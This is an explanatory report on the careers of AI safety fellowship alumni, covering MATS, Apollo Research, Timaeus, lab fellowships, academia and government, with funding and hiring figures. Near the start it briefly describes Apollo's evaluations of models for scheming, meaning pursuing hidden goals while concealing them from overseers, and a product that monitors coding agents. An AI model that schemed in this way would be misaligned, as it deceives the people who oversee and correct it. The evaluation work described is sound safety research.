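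Apollo's first money came from Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, in a grant listed as *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo set out to test models for scheming, meaning pursuing their own goals while hiding this from the people in charge. It soon found partners outside the community. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. The labs have published Apollo's results in their reports on new models, from o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*.

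In January 2026 Apollo stopped operating under a charity that had held its funds and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It also raised money from investors, led by 50Y, a venture capital firm that backs science and technology start-ups in general. Other investors, such as Juniper Ventures, specialize in AI safety.

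Apollo Research's main product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It lets a company set rules for all the agents its engineers use, and shows the security team what each agent is doing. Its potential customers therefore include any business that uses such agents, even one with no connection to AI alignment. Apollo has been advertising for product engineers and for an engineer to work directly with customers. These jobs call for skills that are common in the software industry, so Apollo may hire more of its staff from outside the alignment community than it did as a research nonprofit. Since Watcher is new, the job openings are evidence of Apollo's plans rather than its sales.

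Apollo has kept its ties to the community as it has grown. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research. The first director appointed to guard its mission was Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, where Larsen works. Hobbhahn has also returned to MATS as a mentor. A new fellow can therefore learn from an alumnus and then apply for a job at his company, which also works for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fellow hired there would have an employer with ties to the community but may work largely with people outside it.

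### Timaeus

Timaeus studies how structure emerges inside a model during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects what a model learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Hoogland became interested in the subject during MATS and helped organize a conference on it in Berkeley in the summer of 2023.

When Timaeus launched that October, almost all of its budget came from a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a platform on which selected people give away donors' money. Timaeus named four main backers of the grant, starting with Evan Hubinger, who had been Hoogland's mentor, and Kidd, who was running MATS. Hubinger also became an adviser. They had good reason to trust Hoogland because they had been able to watch the research develop over several months. But two of the people who trained Hoogland therefore funded the organization before anyone less connected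 to Hoogland had given a comparable amount.

Kidd's positions outside MATS show how closely training, office space and funding can be connected. According to Kidd's biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, the MATS head also co-founded LISA, where many extension fellows work, and sits on its board. The biography also lists Kidd as an adviser to Pivotal and a board member of Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations.

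Larger funders then supported Timaeus, and by early 2025 it had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year. Open Philanthropy could have provided more than half of that, since its two grants that January totaled $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. A job at an organization like this can be nearly as temporary as independent research. For positions due to start in early 2026, Timaeus offered hourly contracts tied to grants of six months to a year.

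Unlike Apollo, Timaeus has no commercial product, and its outside contacts are mostly academic. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the research agenda and is now Timaeus's director of research. The early collaborators also included a statistician at Melbourne and a neuroscientist at Brown University. MATS would probably not have reached these researchers by itself, since they came to the work through its mathematics. Timaeus has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, on how to tell whether a model passes a test because it has memorized the answers. They have also worked on how far a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can be compressed, which affects how easy they are to steal.

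Hoogland now also mentors new fellows at MATS, the program that led to Timaeus, according to MATS's page *Jesse Hoogland*.

After the work with AISI, researchers from Timaeus and from AISI's alignment team announced a large new nonprofit in June 2026, first called Sequent and now Resolution. It will use mathematical theory and automated research to look for stronger reasons to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system would be safe. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the founders believe alignment research is not on track. Contact with an alumni-founded organization can thus also draw people out of government, in this case into another nonprofit.

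## How many alumni join frontier AI companies, and to do what?

No published count gives the share of alumni who work at frontier labs. In the available figures, only a few percent have lab jobs outside the safety teams, and the number on those teams is unknown. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows from its own fellowship have joined the company to work on safety. People in the AI safety community disagree about whether donors should pay to prepare researchers for such jobs.

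### Counts of alumni at labs

MATS reported that more than 200 people who finished the program before 2025 worked at labs, government bodies and nonprofits. This is the largest figure that includes lab employees. Fewer than 350 people had finished by then, and 80% of them, or fewer than 280, were still in the field, so at least 70% of that group worked for these kinds of employer. The three labs on the list could account for most of the 200 or only a few dozen.

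The 2024 survey implies that no more than about half of its respondents worked at labs. Lab employees would normally have chosen either capabilities or alignment and control, and at most 36 of the 72 respondents chose one of these. The real share must have been lower, because the alignment group also included people at nonprofits such as MIRI. When a reader asked what percentage of alumni worked at a lab in any role, MATS explained how lab employees had classified themselves but had no percentage to offer.

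In the LinkedIn dataset, an estimated 4.5% of people from the nine fellowships, or about 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Even if all 30 had been MATS fellows, they would make up 14% of the 218 MATS profiles. The estimate rests on the same quick judgments as the dataset's retention rate, and it doesn't show how many of the 30 were making models more powerful, since labs also employ lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. The much higher percentages in *Where do MATS alumni go?* are unusable.

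### The corrected capabilities figure

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to the 2024 survey were working on AI capabilities. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one respondent.

The original 7% was five people out of 72. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the group the survey covered. Another two had first answered in September 2024, after MATS had drawn up its statistics. Adding those two to the one who remained gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considered this figure misleading because it adds only the late respondents who worked on capabilities and leaves out several other alumni who also answered late. Including every late answer would have put the share below 4.1%. Kidd had quoted a similar figure, 3.7%, in a discussion earlier that year.

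The three people's descriptions of their jobs are more informative than the percentage. According to MATS, one was on the pretraining team at Anthropic and another did both alignment and pretraining there. The third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator run by the investor Entrepreneur First. Only the first was clearly doing capabilities work at a frontier lab, and the third probably belongs in a different category.

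Response bias could matter more here than for the retention rate, since alumni who now train more powerful models may expect the program to disapprove and not respond. If one in ten of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't respond had such a job, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, which is still small but four times the published figure. Some alumni also change teams. Kidd mentioned one who joined a capabilities team at a lab and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

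### How the counts classify a lab job

The same job can appear under quite different headings:

| Count | Researcher on a lab's safety team | Engineer who makes a lab's models more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | Alignment or control (49%), though some also chose capabilities | Capabilities (1.4%) |
| LinkedIn dataset | Working in AI safety (about 80%) | At a frontier lab outside the safety teams (4.5%) |
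| MATS's total of more than 200 | Included | Left out, unless MATS considered the job safety or security work |

An alumnus who joins the interpretability team at Google DeepMind therefore raises the retention rate but isn't counted separately as a lab employee. This is the most important gap in the data for anyone who wants to know how many alumni have moved from small nonprofits to large companies.

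A team's name is also an imperfect guide to what its work does, because a researcher on a safety team can help improve a product without having chosen capabilities work. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that all safety work is fundamentally capabilities work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favor the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract a lot of money and many more developers. Kidd was undecided about whether it had sped up AI progress unnecessarily, since someone else would probably have developed it soon.

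### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic says it started its fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months with mentors from the company. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Kidd believed it accepted about 2% of applicants, compared with 4–7% at MATS, depending on where in the application process one starts counting.

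Anthropic's published hiring figures measure different things. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, its announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, says that over 40% of the first cohort became full-time employees. That was only about five to seven people if the cohort was as small as planned. In its announcement for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic said that over 35% of fellows across past cohorts had joined to work full-time on AI safety. For 200 people, that would be about 70, but the actual number is probably somewhat lower because the 200 seem to include a cohort that had not yet finished.

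The third figure comes from a job advertisement, in which Anthropic (2026) wrote that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a job offer. If no cohort had an offer rate above 50% and more than 35% of all fellows joined, then at least 70% of those with an offer accepted it. The fellowship evidently works as a long job trial, and Anthropic asks that applicants be interested in working there full-time.

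These rates can't be compared with MATS's 80% retention rate, which covers every employer in the field. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

The program also now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort. Two, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine learning systems, cover methods that any developer needs to build stronger models. Another covers economics and policy. A future hiring rate for the whole program would therefore combine safety researchers with other staff unless Anthropic continued to report them separately.

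OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The company pays outside researchers to work with its mentors on subjects such as safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, and expects each to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI (2026) did not promise fellows a job. The first fellows are still in the program, so nobody can know yet how many the company will hire.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
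|---|---|---|
| First cohort | Early 2025 | September 2026 |
| Length | Four months | Just under five months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week in the United States | Monthly stipend |
| Access to models | Mostly open models and public interfaces | Credits for public interfaces, no access to internal systems |
| Place of work | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote |
| Hired by the lab afterwards | More than 35% of past fellows | Not yet known |

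Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, for their fellowships. Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the Berkeley office where Anthropic's fellows work. OpenAI's fellows can work there too, and OpenAI's applicants send their questions to a Constellation address. Someone who chooses a lab's fellowship over MATS may therefore still apply through an AI safety organization and spend the program among people from the AI safety community.

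### Do MATS alumni use these fellowships to reach the labs?

Some MATS alumni joined labs before the lab fellowships existed. During MATS in summer 2023, Nina Panickssery wrote a paper on steering a language model by changing its internal activity. The paper won an award at a leading conference on computational linguistics, and Panickssery then joined Anthropic as a research scientist, according to MATS. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which deliberately builds models with particular flaws in order to study them. The respondent wanted to do useful alignment research, learn how a frontier lab works, and save money.

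Other alumni, including several from the spring 2024 extension, found the direct route harder. A second fellowship in a lab's own program would be an obvious next step for them, but nobody has published a count of how many take one. No lab fellowship appears among the most common moves in the LinkedIn dataset. This is weak evidence that few alumni take one, because the dataset's compiler collected the profiles in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic's program was only a few months old.

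The programs do overlap in their research. Anthropic credits its fellows with AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, software that holds and transfers digital money. Kidd described evidently the same project as a MATS paper written with Anthropic's red team, the group that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. So a MATS fellow can work closely with a lab without first joining its fellowship.

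MATS also accepts people who are ineligible for Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic requires fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and doesn't sponsor visas for them, although it does for permanent employees. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. For researchers who can't work in those three countries, MATS may be the more realistic way to impress a lab.

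### Should donors train people for the labs?

When MATS asked fellows which employers interested them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. In a comment on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Akash, who worked in AI policy, doubted that most fellows could do the most good at these companies. The labs are popular and pay well, so they can attract technical talent much more easily than governments can. Akash asked whether the best use of a training program was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs", the companies that build ever larger models.

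Kidd replied that the survey was mainly to show which employers to invite to a careers fair, and that the fellows were naturally interested in the labs, since 44% of their research was on interpretability and 17% on overseeing or controlling AI, subjects on which labs had leading teams. Akash answered that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows and so largely determines the fellows' interests. ERA, for example, planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance. Kidd said that MATS had asked 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security to mentor or to pass on the invitation, but only a few had come forward.

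Akash's point about selection is strong. The survey can't show what young safety researchers in general want, because MATS had already picked people to work on subjects that labs specialize in. The mix of subjects has since changed. In January 2026, Kidd put interpretability at 26% of the program and evaluations, which outside organizations often carry out, at 27%. Governance was still only 10%.

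The objection is stronger because a lab that hires a MATS alumnus gets a researcher trained with charitable money. MATS's funders have included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors, while Kidd estimated that even a junior engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year. If the alumnus's mentor works at the lab, the company has also had months to observe the candidate. A lab can pay for this itself, as Anthropic does through its own fellowship, which has a weekly stipend about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026.

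Kidd saw the same arrangement as a benefit. Senior researchers on safety teams can hire people they have worked with for up to six and a half months and whose motives they have had time to judge. In Kidd's view, a better pool of applicants should also lead labs to hire more safety researchers. This claim matters because, if a lab has a fixed number of safety positions, donors are mostly paying to improve its choice of candidates. Kidd said in 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, which suggests that good candidates were adding to the team rather than displacing one another. But a company growing that quickly can presumably also afford to train people itself.

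Critics also worry that respected safety researchers make a company look more responsible than it is. They can point to OpenAI's safety fellowship, which, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company announced on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing may be a coincidence, since such a program takes a while to prepare. The larger problem is that fellows without access to internal systems can't do the job of a safety team inside the company, however good their papers are.

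### Motives and judgment

Another worry is that fellows want to join labs for the money and status. In response, Kidd cited mentors' ratings of how strongly each fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort was motivated by reducing AI risk. A score of 5 out of 10 meant the fellow might switch to something else if safety work became too inconvenient. The median was 8, and 85% of fellows scored 6 or higher.

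Another commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors worked at labs themselves and had made the very choice in question. Kidd then broke the ratings down by mentor:

| Mentor's employer | Average rating of fellows' motivation | Fellows rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7.3 | 78% |
| Elsewhere | 8.0 | 90% |

Lab mentors clearly did not rate fellows more generously than other mentors did. Kidd thought they were probably both stricter and working with somewhat less committed fellows. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. If that is right, the fellows closest to the labs were also the most likely to drift away from safety. The ratings are not enough to separate the two explanations, because each mentor rated their own fellows. The difference is modest, and most fellows with lab mentors still scored well.

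Kidd took the risk seriously enough to plan a workshop on safety culture at labs. Kidd thought well-meaning young researchers could change their values after joining a company or find it hard to raise the alarm. Kidd would still prefer a capabilities team to include people who care about AI risk, but had to weigh this against the extra research skill MATS had given them.

### Does safety research need a frontier lab?

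Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged being biased, defended the fellows' interest in labs. He argued that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) should have an excellent alignment team, that some alignment research needs direct access to the newest models, and that labs are good places for inexperienced researchers to learn engineering. He was defending only jobs on alignment and similar teams, and agreed that it would be bad if fellows were joining capabilities teams.

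Whether safety researchers need privileged access to frontier models depends on what they study. Kidd said in 2026 that most interpretability research doesn't need the newest models, because downloadable models are now as capable as the frontier models of a short time ago. Research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs frontier models more, because new problems are likely to appear in them first. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and more than 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, so a good deal of early-career safety research is evidently possible without privileged access.

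Only the company that controls a model can add a new method to the model's safeguards, as Anthropic did with its fellow's defense against jailbreaks.

### The case of Joe Carlsmith

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is one of the best-known examples of the choice that alumni face, though he did not come through MATS himself. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led its research on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining to help design the character of the company's model, Claude, and the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

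Carlsmith thought this work could reduce the risks from AI and might be the most useful thing he could do, though he said he was uncertain. A few people write the instructions that shape a model used by a very large number of people, and an outsider can only comment on the result. He believes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, supports limits on how quickly its capabilities advance, and did not argue that the labs are safe. He intended to keep thinking and writing independently.

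Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who also moved to Anthropic, has made a broader case for working at such a company. He argues that it can develop cheap safety measures that competitors may copy, and test policies that governments could later require. He adds that the company learns early what advanced AI can do, which regulators need to know.

The opposing argument is that these benefits depend on what the company does when safety becomes expensive. In 2022 Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, said the company would stay close to the frontier to study safety but would not race ahead. Investors have since valued it at $380 billion, and some critics in the effective altruism community argue that its leaders have broken or quietly dropped important safety commitments. If competition can lead a company to break its promises, it can also lead it to ignore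 its safety staff. Those staff would then make the models more useful and the company more attractive to customers and recruits, without being able to stop a dangerous release. Governments and independent evaluators would lose their expertise, and the staff would be less free to criticize their employer publicly.

Pay can also affect judgment. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but recognized that they might still distort his incentives. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, arguing that someone who helps evaluate Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to any alumnus who accepts company shares as part of a safety job.

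Safety research has demonstrably changed how labs safeguard the models they release, so on this point the defenders of joining a lab have the better evidence. It is much less clear that safety staff can prevent or delay a release. An alumnus who wants to influence release decisions therefore has less reason to be confident about joining a lab than one who wants to improve safeguards.

### Is a lab safety team outside the network?

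A job on a lab's safety team counts as integration when measured by sector, but it may do little to bring alumni into contact with people who think differently about AI risk. At Anthropic, their colleagues include people who used to work for the community's largest funder. Some alumni also join the program's teaching staff. Panickssery, for example, has since mentored several groups of fellows at MATS and SPAR. When people move back and forth between safety teams and training programs, the two groups come to share many assumptions.

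The few alumni who work outside a lab's safety teams may well have more daily contact with people outside the alignment community. An engineer on a pretraining team works with colleagues who were hired for their technical skill and may have little interest in alignment. By the community's own standards, this is often the least welcome outcome, because the engineer may be helping to build the systems that the program was founded to make safe.

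## Do alumni enter academia, and do academics use their work?

The main alumni counts don't give the share who work or study at universities. Some alumni do, but many of them were already doctoral students and returned to their studies. About 70% of the people from MATS's fifth to eighth programs had published something by May 2026, and papers by MATS participants have more than 12,300 citations. That total doesn't show how many come from academics outside the AI safety community.

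### Doctorates and university posts

MATS asked alumni in its 2025 survey whether they worked in academia, but the table in *Where do MATS alumni go?* has no column for it. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 80% of the people in the dataset were still in the field, and most of those worked at nonprofits. That leaves less than 40% of the dataset working on AI safety at universities, labs, other companies and government bodies combined. The share in academia could still be above 40%, because some of the 20% who had left the field may be at universities, and the compiler may have counted some universities as nonprofits.

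The closest thing to a count is MATS's follow-up of 18 people from its spring 2024 extension, four of whom (22%) were doing a PhD. Most of the 18 had come from the winter 2023–24 program. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 28% of that program's fellows had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 10% had finished, so about 18% were still studying. That rate would give about three PhD students in a group of 18, so finding four is consistent with no net movement into academia.

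MATS deliberately recruits from universities. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* reports that 12 of the 90 fellows in summer 2024 had a PhD and 11 were working on one. Kidd also said that MATS was trying to attract top doctoral students in computer science and should therefore pay more than their universities did. He thought it should still pay less than a Google internship, to favor people who cared about the cause. A program like this could easily draw as many people out of academia as it sends into it.

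Alumni who described their work to MATS in 2024 were moving both into and out of academia. The respondent who had gone back to Imperial College London was trying to turn an idea from the MATS extension into a PhD project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. A third planned to stay in graduate school and apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety. But the respondent about to join Anthropic expected to pause their PhD "for the foreseeable future". MATS wrote that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, but did not say how many.

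One respondent had got more people at their university interested in alignment research, and their adviser was going to teach a safety course the next semester. The respondent thought MATS had brought this forward by more than six months. Another respondent said their relationship with their PhD supervisor had suffered slightly because they went away for a fellowship unrelated to their doctorate.

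Probably few alumni are professors yet, if only because MATS is young. Someone who started a PhD in autumn 2022, after the first program, might be finishing it about now. Fellows who already had doctorates could have become professors sooner, but the surveys don't show whether any did.

The academic calendar makes it difficult to move quickly into a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 guide aimed partly at people leaving MATS and ARENA, says that many doctoral programs accept applications until mid-December for a start the following September. A fellow who finishes MATS in August and then applies has to wait about a year to start. The guide recommends applying anyway, because an application usually takes a few days to a few weeks and the applicant can decline an offer if something better comes up. It describes a PhD as much more stable than short grants, with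 about as much freedom.

### How many alumni publish

In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common form was a LessWrong post, which 45% of respondents had written. About a third of those who published had used only other forms. LessWrong posts get quick comments from other alignment researchers but no formal peer review, and academics outside the community are unlikely to come across them. One respondent wanted other people to use their results in their own work, and worried that the results would get "some LW upvotes" and then be forgotten.

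More recent data seem to cover only papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker that records the papers and citations of fellows from the fifth program on, and assigns each person to the last phase they took part in.

| MATS program | Published, main phase only | Published, stayed for the extension | Published, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
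| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| Ninth (early 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | Not yet listed | 14% |

Leaving out the ninth program, 203 of 295 people (69%) had published. This is a better result than the 68% from 2024, because the earlier figure included blog posts and covered only people who answered a survey.

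In every program where some participants stayed for the extension and others didn't, those who stayed were more likely to have published. They had several more months of funded research, but MATS had also selected them for the quality of their work, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra time helped.

The ninth program's rate is low mostly because its fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those from the sixth. Projects from a ten-week program often need more experiments before submission, and leading machine learning conferences then take several months to review them. For example, when MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 12 of the 33 respondents from the eighth program (36%) had published something. By May 2026, the tracker had papers for 59% of everyone in that program.

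Fellows also differ in experience when they arrive. MATS tested whether information from applications could predict who would publish. Its models ranked a fellow who published above one who didn't 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true accuracy is probably lower, because MATS tested each model on the same few dozen people used to build it. For the eighth and ninth programs, the strongest predictor was how reviewers had scored the applicant's earlier publications. Some of the papers therefore come from people who already knew how to get research published.

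### Papers at leading conferences

In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals, and a paper at a leading one has passed review by researchers who may have no connection to AI safety. The percentages in *Where do MATS alumni go?* imply that 35 of 106 respondents (33%) had such a paper:

| MATS program | Respondents | With a paper at a leading conference |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 10 | 3 (30%) |
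| Fifth | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Sixth | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| Seventh | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Eighth | 33 | 6 (18%) |

The decline after the fifth program again reflects how little time the later fellows had had. These answers come from the same table as the impossible figures for frontier labs, but its publication data look sound. In the sixth and seventh programs, 74% and 73% of respondents had published, close to the tracker's 76% and 77%. In the fifth, all ten respondents had published, compared with only 65% of the people in the tracker, which shows how small samples can mislead.

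Publication results roughly matched mentors' expectations. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. Seven of the ten respondents from that program later reported a paper at a top conference, though not necessarily as first author. The share was lower for the spring 2024 extension, even counting conferences of any rank. MATS reported that 75% of the extension's fellows released results, such as a paper, forum post or code, and that 57% of those fellows, or about 43% of the whole group, had work accepted at a conference.

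### What 12,300 citations can show

MATS said in a mid-2026 recruitment notice that its participants had co-authored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. That is about 60 citations per paper, but a few papers probably account for much of the total. In the tracker, the typical fellow from the fifth program had one paper, while the average number of citations was above 40.

Citations take even longer to build up than papers. The average was 33–38 for the sixth program, 10–19 for the seventh and 8 or less for the eighth. If these are averages per person, all the fellows in the tracker have about 6,800 citations between them, some counted twice because fellows write papers together. Much of the 12,300 would then come from the first four programs, which had far fewer people, so the total would largely reflect what fellows did in 2022 and 2023.

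A total as large as 12,300 citations shows that other researchers read the MATS papers and found them relevant enough to mention, but not who those researchers are. The citations could come from 12,300 papers that each cite one MATS paper, which would mean a very wide readership, or from 1,230 papers that each cite ten, which is what one would expect from a small group working on the same problems. Alumni, their mentors and the nonprofits that hire them have good reason to cite one another because they often build directly on each other's results.

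A better measure would take the citing papers and exclude those with an author who had been a fellow or mentor, as well as those funded mainly by the community. The remaining papers would represent the outside readership. Someone would then have to read a sample of them, because a paper that tests or extends a method is much stronger evidence of use than one that lists it among twenty others in its introduction.

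### How one paper reached academics

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which Nina Panickssery wrote during MATS in summer 2023, shows why it matters who cites a paper. It describes a way to steer a language model using pairs of prompts that are identical except that one ends with an answer showing some behavior, such as flattery, and the other with an answer that doesn't. The researchers record the model's internal activity on both prompts and average the difference over many pairs. Adding this average to the model's activity while it writes makes the behavior more common, and subtracting it makes the behavior less common.

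The paper appeared at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a mainstream academic conference. Two of its six authors listed Harvard and the University of Göttingen alongside Anthropic, and a third, Alexander Turner, was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. But Turner and another author, Evan Hubinger, were MATS mentors. A count of papers with university authors would include this one even though the collaboration formed largely within the network.

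Academics did take up the method. Tan, Chanin, Lynch and colleagues (2024), most of them at University College London, tested it in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that its effect varied widely between inputs and that, for some behaviors, it broke down when they made reasonable changes to the prompt. An isolated field would lack this kind of outside criticism. But the study was only partly independent of the program, because co-author Adrià Garriga-Alonso had been a MATS mentor the previous winter.

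### A PhD or a fellowship?

People in the community disagree about whether newcomers should do a PhD. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the field is short of research leads, meaning people who can develop a new research agenda, judge which ideas deserve testing, and supervise others. They estimate that it takes about five years to become one. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once if it won't work. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore learns much faster than someone who has to finish each project to find out.

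A doctorate also gives students several years of funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. Students have to publish at conferences, so they learn to write for machine learning researchers in general. Gleave and colleagues think this matters for anyone who wants readers beyond their coworkers and LessWrong. They don't recommend a PhD for most jobs in AI safety, and say that a good engineering team is a better place to learn to run experiments.

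Their article mainly compares doctorates with independent research and ordinary jobs, but readers brought up MATS. One pointed to its growing list of mentors as evidence that experienced researchers are willing to teach. Another replied that mentors may meet fellows every week, but only for a limited time, while good research judgment probably takes years to develop. A third admired MATS but considered it tiny, and thought only universities could train researchers in large numbers. MATS has grown since that 2024 discussion, so the objection about size is now weaker, but the one about time still applies.

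*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes the opposite case. Its author, who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, argues that most academic papers never influence anyone who builds or regulates AI, partly because academics learn late, or not at all, which problems are urgent inside the companies. The author adds that doctoral students lack the computing power and model access for some of the most relevant experiments, often work alone, and tend to be unhappy. The essay recommends trying a job, an internship or a fellowship first, and committing to a PhD only with a good reason.

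The two sides partly agree. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* accepts that a doctorate is a good way to develop research judgment, and Gleave and colleagues accept most of the usual criticisms of doctorates but think the alternatives are usually worse. Many people also do both a PhD and a program like MATS, which had 11 doctoral students in summer 2024. A reader who defended PhDs called them the easiest source of research funding for people who don't yet have one.

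Gleave and colleagues say that a PhD looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. One reader objected that even a forecast of "within ten years" allows for its arrival next year, which favors starting research immediately. Another replied that a few people produce most of the valuable research, and that if a doctorate made someone's work three times as good, they could spend half the available time on the degree and still achieve 50% more. The factor of three is a guess, and the argument fails if the important decisions come before the student graduates.

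The article against doing a PhD also contains the best argument for one as a way to spread ideas beyond the community. A person who takes a doctoral place because of AI safety may displace someone with no interest in the subject, in which case one more person works on it. If an AI safety nonprofit loses the same candidate, it will usually hire someone else who already cares about AI risk. The student also spends years among academics who may never have considered AI safety.

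Much of the advice to doctoral students weakens this effect. Gleave and colleagues warn that a PhD does little to teach students whether their research matters for safety, and suggest making up for this through AI safety workshops, shared offices and internships. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises against universities with no AI safety community or AI industry nearby. When a reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* asked where to apply, the reply was that Berkeley had historically had the most people thinking about the subject and was closely tied to the local safety community. This advice is sensible for students who want useful feedback, but it sends many of those who enter academia to the places where the network is already strongest.

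## How do alumni reach government?

Some alumni apply for government jobs through the normal hiring process after a research fellowship. Others join a placement program, which pays them to work in a government office or a think tank for several months or longer. The best-known placement programs are Horizon in Washington and Talos in Brussels. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni went on to jobs in policy and government, and Talos reports that 70% went on to jobs in AI policy and safety. Both count think tank work as policy work, so the share of alumni employed by a government is unknown but probably a good deal lower.

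### Research fellowships and public AI institutes

MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS leave their fellows to find their own jobs. A fellow who wants to work in government finishes the program with a piece of research and a supervisor who can recommend them, but goes through the same recruitment as other candidates.

GovAI's alumni have the widest range of government employers. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a website that republished an announcement of GovAI's Washington fellowship, lists the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, the US Senate, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, the British government and EU institutions. The list has no numbers or dates, so it may include only one person at each employer. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) came out about six months after the fellowship ended, but it covers the fellows'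 research projects, not their jobs.

ERA publishes a selective list of 27 alumni. Three of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and one at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another ten work at organizations that mainly do policy research, such as RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and GovAI. So 4 of the 27 work in policy, or 14 if think tanks count.

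Public AI institutes suit people with technical training because the institutes test models themselves. Their staff also already know some of the fellows. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that AISI staff are among MATS's mentors on evaluations, and fellows on GovAI's applied track have worked on projects that AISI submitted. A fellow can therefore spend months on a problem that matters to AISI before applying for a job there, which gives AISI more to judge them on than an ordinary application would.

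Alumni can also contribute to a government's work without joining it. One 2024 fellow at IAPS led the consultation of civil society groups before the Paris AI Action Summit, an international meeting hosted by the French government. The Future Society, the nonprofit where the fellow's supervisor worked, then hired the fellow to continue working on the summit. A count of alumni by sector would include this only as a move to a nonprofit.

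### Why MATS sends few people into government

Governance made up about 10% of MATS's winter 2025–26 program, and Kidd said this share had barely changed in two years. MATS asks a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organizations to rate all mentor applicants, and these ratings largely decide who is accepted. The committee has rated governance researchers relatively low, although many of its members work on governance.

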